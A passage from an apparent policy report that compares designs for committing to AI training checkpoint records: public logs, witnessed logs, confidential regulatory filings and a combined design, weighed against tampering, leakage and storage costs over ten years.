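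Model checkpoints are too large to treat like this. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes, so 92 nightly copies would need roughly 75 terabytes, not counting the data needed to resume training. The variant that audits in stages lets the developer delete each stage's checkpoints after the auditor has checked its sample. SciCheck's similar method reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in tests. For a record that has to last ten years, the developer should also keep the auditor's signed result, since nobody will be able to repeat the check.

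### The four designs compared

The table assumes that the developer files a salted commitment with one agency, which issues receipts but doesn't publish a root.

| Problem | Public log without witnesses | Witnessed log | Confidential filing | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdating | Old checkpoints expose it, if somebody kept them | Witnesses' dated signatures expose it | Prevented if the agency is honest | Requires help from the agency, the log and several witnesses |
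| Substitution | Anyone with a recent enough checkpoint can detect it | Honest witnesses refuse to sign the altered log | An insider can do it, and only the developer's receipt would show it | Requires changing both anchors |
| Split views | Possible until people compare checkpoints | Requires several dishonest witnesses | The agency can create one, or the developer can by using two agencies | As for a witnessed log, and agencies can compare log positions |
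| Surplus commitments | Possible under several names | Possible under several names | The agency can count them if it knows the developer's affiliates | Only the countersigned entry counts |
| Leakage | Timing and number of entries | Timing and number of entries | Nothing public unless files leak | Some timing, plus the risk of a leak at the agency |
| Lost records | The developer must keep its own copy | The developer must keep its own copy | Recoverable if the agency has the opening | Recoverable if the agency has the opening |

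The combined design is the strongest in the first four rows, but it reveals more than a filing alone. None of the four designs would detect a false record without outside evidence.

### The case for filing alone

A filing may be enough if only the regulator will ever check the record. The log mainly protects others from a dishonest or careless regulator, so it adds work for little benefit if the regulator is reliable and no outsider has a right to an answer.

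The combined design adds considerable work over ten years. The developer has to keep log receipts and the public keys of witnesses, many of which are still test services, and depends on verification software of a kind that has had serious flaws. With a filing alone, the developer needs its record, its salt and one signed acceptance message. An agency that deals with a few dozen developers could check their filings by hand.

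More parties also mean more false alarms, for example when a log operator restores an old backup. With a single anchor, there is no second version that could conflict with it.

The developer's legal obligations also come from the filing. If no law requires the developer to open the commitment in a log entry, the developer can choose not to.

Filing is also the most discreet choice, because rivals see no entries. A developer that worries about being watched may accept a filing requirement but fight a publication requirement. If that opposition would block a publication rule, the simpler filing rule is more useful, even if publication would work better.

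Starting with filings still allows stronger protection later. Once the agency starts publishing a root, an auditor can tell whether anyone has changed an old filing since then, but not whether anyone changed it before.
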